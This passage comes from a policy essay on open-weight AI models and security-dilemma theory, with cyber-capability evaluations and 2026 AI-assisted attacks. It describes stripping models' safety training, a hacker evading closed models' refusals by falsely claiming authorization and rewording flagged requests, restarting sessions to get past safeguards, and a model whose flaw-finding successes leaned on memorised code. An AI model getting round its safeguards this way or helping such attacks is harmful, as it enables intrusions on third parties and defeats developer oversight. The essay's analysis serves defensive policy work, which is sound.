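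A criminal who removes a model's safeguards wants to use the model, not to protect himself from its developer, and would want it even if every developer were obviously peaceful. The developer's hardening threatens him only by getting in his way. Jervis expected peaceful states to relax once they recognized one another as peaceful, but nothing comparable could happen here. The only part of the theory that still applies is the relative cost of attack and defense, which favors the attacker, at least when the safeguard is training the model to refuse. The attacker's advantage is less certain when the developer has filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

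Jervis expected that when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they get warning of an attack, because building offensive forces usually takes time and is hard to hide. Developers of open-weight models lack this kind of warning, because someone can remove a model's safeguards in a few minutes on a private computer. Their best warning is their own decision to publish the model, since versions without safeguards tend to appear soon afterward.

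A company that repairs a downloaded model is in a much better position. The repair affects only its own copy, so nobody else has reason to fear it, and according to the better estimates, it costs no more than the attack did. Confidence in this conclusion is only moderate because restoring refusals doesn't remove everything a stranger might have hidden in the model.

Security testers and the public come closest to a real security dilemma. Both want to be safe, and each can make the other less safe without meaning to. Testers who publish a stripped model also make it available to criminals. When developers try to protect the public by training models to refuse more requests, they can leave defenders without help, as happened to Hugging Face's staff during the break-in.

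These reactions could reinforce each other. Stricter refusals would send more defenders to stripped models, more stripped models would bring more misuse, and misuse would lead to calls for stricter refusals and removals. There is some evidence for parts of this cycle. Weidmann, for example, was working to keep his tool available in case sites like Hugging Face removed stripped models. But that is one person's response, and nobody has shown that the whole cycle occurs. The public also acts through developers, hosts and governments, which have other motives, rather than arming itself as a rival state would.

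It is also unclear whether defense has the advantage for this pair. Michigan Public's article cites security researchers who think companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may still be ahead of attackers using open-weight ones. That lead depends on defenders having better models and could shrink as open-weight models improve.

The case is weakest for states. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes an intense AI rivalry between the United States and China. Chinese companies publish powerful models, while the larger American companies mostly don't. The American government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, and President Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security. But Chatham House argues that both governments are concerned with who may have AI rather than with what the models do. It doesn't argue that either country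 publishes models to protect itself, or that publishing them makes the other less safe. Competition for customers and influence isn't a security dilemma, whether it is between states or between laboratories that publish models to win business.

Publishing a model also differs from Britain building a fleet to rival Germany's, because a country that publishes weights gives its rival a copy of the model. The rival can run the model, study it and prepare for it, so publication should be less alarming than a secret weapon, though the rival might still fear models that the country kept secret.

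Better evidence could change this placement. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built railways, Britain would have wasted its money, but if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, so the memo concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither built. If a government or laboratory had reasoned the same way, arguing that it had to publish its models because a rival's models would otherwise endanger it, that would be good evidence of a security dilemma.

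## From altered weights to harm in the world

People strip a model's safety training to do something else with it, such as break into a company's network. If the offense-defense balance concerns the outcome of a war rather than single battles, as Glaser and Kaufmann say, then stripping a model is only one battle. To cause harm, the attacker still needs the skill to use the model and a model that is good at the task, and the victim's defenses have to fail.

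Cyberattacks are the best case for tracing the path from altered weights to harm, because researchers have tested how well open-weight models can hack and security agencies report on real attacks.

### How well open-weight models can hack

AISI's July 2026 comparison, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required ten or more years of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

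The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

In AISI's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

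The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. At those prices, $1,000 pays for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with V4-Pro.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones, since nobody was defending them and setting off an alarm had no consequences. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

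Newer models soon did better. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

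The institutes also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is making the target run the attacker's code. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

GLM-5.3 came out the next month and did achieve it. According to Anthropic's figures, relayed in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference, 12 versus 14 percent, could easily be chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

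Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons. Fasano and colleagues also report that the techniques that got around GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude's, a result that favors Anthropic's product. But others also rate GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model on September 17, twelve days before Anthropic published its results. Z.AI, which has the opposite interest, announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one test of finding known flaws.

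The security company Irregular got more modest results when it tested GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed 3 of 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on well-known software may therefore overstate how well the model would do on software it has never seen.

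The gap may have stopped narrowing. Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. That gap is at least as wide as the top of AISI's range for GLM-5.2, although the two groups used different tests. Still, every estimate is in months, and open-weight models have improved a lot within a year. In August 2025, gpt-oss couldn't break into a simulated network without hints, even after OpenAI's expensive training.

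### What the attacker still has to supply

GLM-5.3 is also fairly cheap to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte chips, which would rent for $12 an hour at the price used earlier.

A capable model can make up for much of the skill an attacker lacks, though it may still leave the attacker bad at avoiding the police. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used AI to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS examined his files and found that he often gave the model only vague instructions and left it to find weaknesses, write the attack and collect the data. He also edited his résumé on the computer he was attacking from, which revealed his full name.

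He used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, not an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards. He told the closed models that his victims had authorized the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He reworded those requests and carried on. This is evidence against the idea that a closed model's safeguards reliably stop hackers, despite what Anthropic found in its own simulated tests.

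Safeguards on open-weight models have been even less effective. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the joint test, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Yet the original GLM-5.3 refused about 90 percent of dangerous requests on the public tests that Wright reports. The results probably differ because those tests mostly contain openly harmful requests, while a hacker can describe the same work as a security exercise. Misrepresenting the work this way costs nothing, whereas Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

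Whether stripping outpaces realignment may therefore have little effect on the amount of harm from hacking. Even if refusals had been permanent, someone like the man in Addis Ababa could still have carried out his attacks. Stripping would matter more if developers trained models to refuse a much wider range of security work, but those refusals would also leave more defenders without help.

### Time to prepare

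Developers can give defenders time to get ready before a dangerous ability becomes public. AISI calls this preparation time. If closed models gain an ability months before open-weight models do, defenders can use the closed models in the meantime to find and fix flaws.

Anthropic tried to do this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. The company announced the model on April 7, 2026, and GLM-5.3's weights came out four to five months later.

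Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 with a shorter delay, holding back the weights for two weeks, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The company said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

Such periods are long enough only if defenders can find a flaw, write a fix, send it out and get people to install it in that time. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that programmers could usually write a patch within weeks, so two weeks might not be enough even to write the fix. Four or five months is enough for many individual flaws, but probably not for all of them. After Glasswing had been running for months, an Anthropic researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 at a popular browser. According to Vonk, within a day the model had found several unknown flaws and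 combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

The last two steps also create a danger, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe an experiment at Epoch AI that measured how quickly GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into attacks. They gave it fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet sent to users. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

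| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Closed models' lead in hacking, as AISI estimates it | 4 to 7 months |
| From the announcement of Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights | Between 4 and 5 months |
| Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3's weights | 2 weeks |
| Time between updates to Firefox or Chrome | 1 week |
| GLM-5.3's time to attack Firefox using a published fix | 12 to 48 hours |

If a fix is public for a week before users get it, and an attack takes two days to build, attackers have five days to use the attack. Cutting the wait to one day would stop an attacker who needs two days, but not one who needs 12 hours. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep fixes secret until they are ready to send them out, and release them faster. A longer head start for defenders wouldn't solve this problem, because each new fix gives attackers another opportunity.

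Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, not counting preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, or at least $16,700 for each version it broke. A criminal who wanted only one attack might have to pay for most of that preparation, though a group that shared its methods could spread the cost.

The team also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. Still, the same attackers got opposite results against two browsers with the same model and a similar budget. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition would lead one to expect this, because it defines the balance between a particular attacker and defender, so the model alone doesn't determine it.

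Even for Firefox, the attacks depended on a second flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in the October 27 release, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. An attacker would also have had to get people to visit the page.

### Has the damage happened?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people expected such a model to be disastrous in the wrong hands. GLM-5.3 has made similar abilities available to anyone, so their prediction can now be checked against events.

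Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He quotes that post, "The cyber risk discourse is broken", in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He went further and suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. There would have been more attacks, he wrote, but the change would have looked like an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk.

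Researchers then disclosed one critical flaw after another in widely used software, in a month people called "Black October". By the end of it, Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He now expects the software industry to go through an expensive, difficult change in how it works. He also points out that a flaw is only one part of an attack, and he takes the strain on people responding to the disclosures as a sign that the system is working.

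Defenders disclose software flaws in order to fix them, so a large number of disclosures isn't in itself evidence of harm. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports figures from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that defends the UK's networks. In one month, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run, patched more than a thousand flaws. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws.

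Three weeks later, the NCSC did report "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used automated tools that security testers had built for their own work, and ran them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some victims suffered outages and others lost control of their systems. One of these tools was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

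The warning weakens Lambert's claim that little had changed but fits his prediction of an acceleration quite well. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. They were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, at least until someone builds tools that favor stealth. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had forecast that attackers would make more use of flaws that organizations knew about but hadn't patched.

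The rise began just after GLM-5.3's release, but the model may not have caused it. The officials didn't publish a count of attacks or say how many involved open models, and the automated tools could explain the rise without any new model. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that hand decisions over to AI, told a conference that older models such as DeepSeek's were already good enough with the right tools. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the AI found and used a flaw within 90 minutes of a very basic request. Loui said attackers could easily get past the older models' safeguards, sometimes just by starting a new session and asking again.

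The lack of a disaster by the end of November is decent but not yet strong evidence against the most alarming predictions, because victims can take months to notice a break-in and some never announce it.

### How spending on defense could change the result

If good practice would stop nearly all of these attacks, the harm depends largely on how many organizations adopt it. Suppose attackers try to break into 1,000 organizations a month and 10 percent have a weakness they can use, so 100 attacks succeed. If AI lets them try 10,000 organizations for the same money and 10 percent are still vulnerable, 1,000 attacks succeed. The vulnerable share would have to fall to 1 percent to bring the number back to 100.

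This resembles the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe described, in which growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The early stage could be worse than the example suggests, because automated tools search more thoroughly than people do. NCSC officials noted that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. Such searches would raise the 10 percent before any improvement in defenses began to lower it.

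The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders have the means to reach the later stage. He says that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software under attack, which they can check with AI before releasing it. He adds that skilled, well-funded attackers could already get into any organization they wanted, so AI adds less to what they can do. He therefore concludes that both closed and open models should be widely available.

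Saxe's argument about resources is persuasive, but more chips don't help a hospital that has nobody to install its updates. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet reliable enough. Saxe himself says the outcome depends on who adopts the technology and how fast, and attackers don't need anyone's approval to try a new tool.

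In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, networks are still easier to defend than published weights. A defender can completely close a known weakness in its own network, but no developer can do that for a model on someone else's computer. However, programmers keep adding flaws to software, and models keep getting better at finding them. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced on December 1, 2026, that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they could reach that level by about mid-2027.

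### Why biology is different

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested for safety and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the lack of a quick solution makes publication more dangerous. A few months of preparation would help much less than it would for software, and a single successful attack could do enormous damage before any defense was ready.

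The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. If those safeguards were only refusals, attackers could soon remove them from an open-weight model. They would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, so removing the refusals leaves them even further from a finished attack in biology than in hacking. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also check their customers and orders.

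But if those barriers fail, there is no quick repair, so keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights is more valuable in biology than in hacking.
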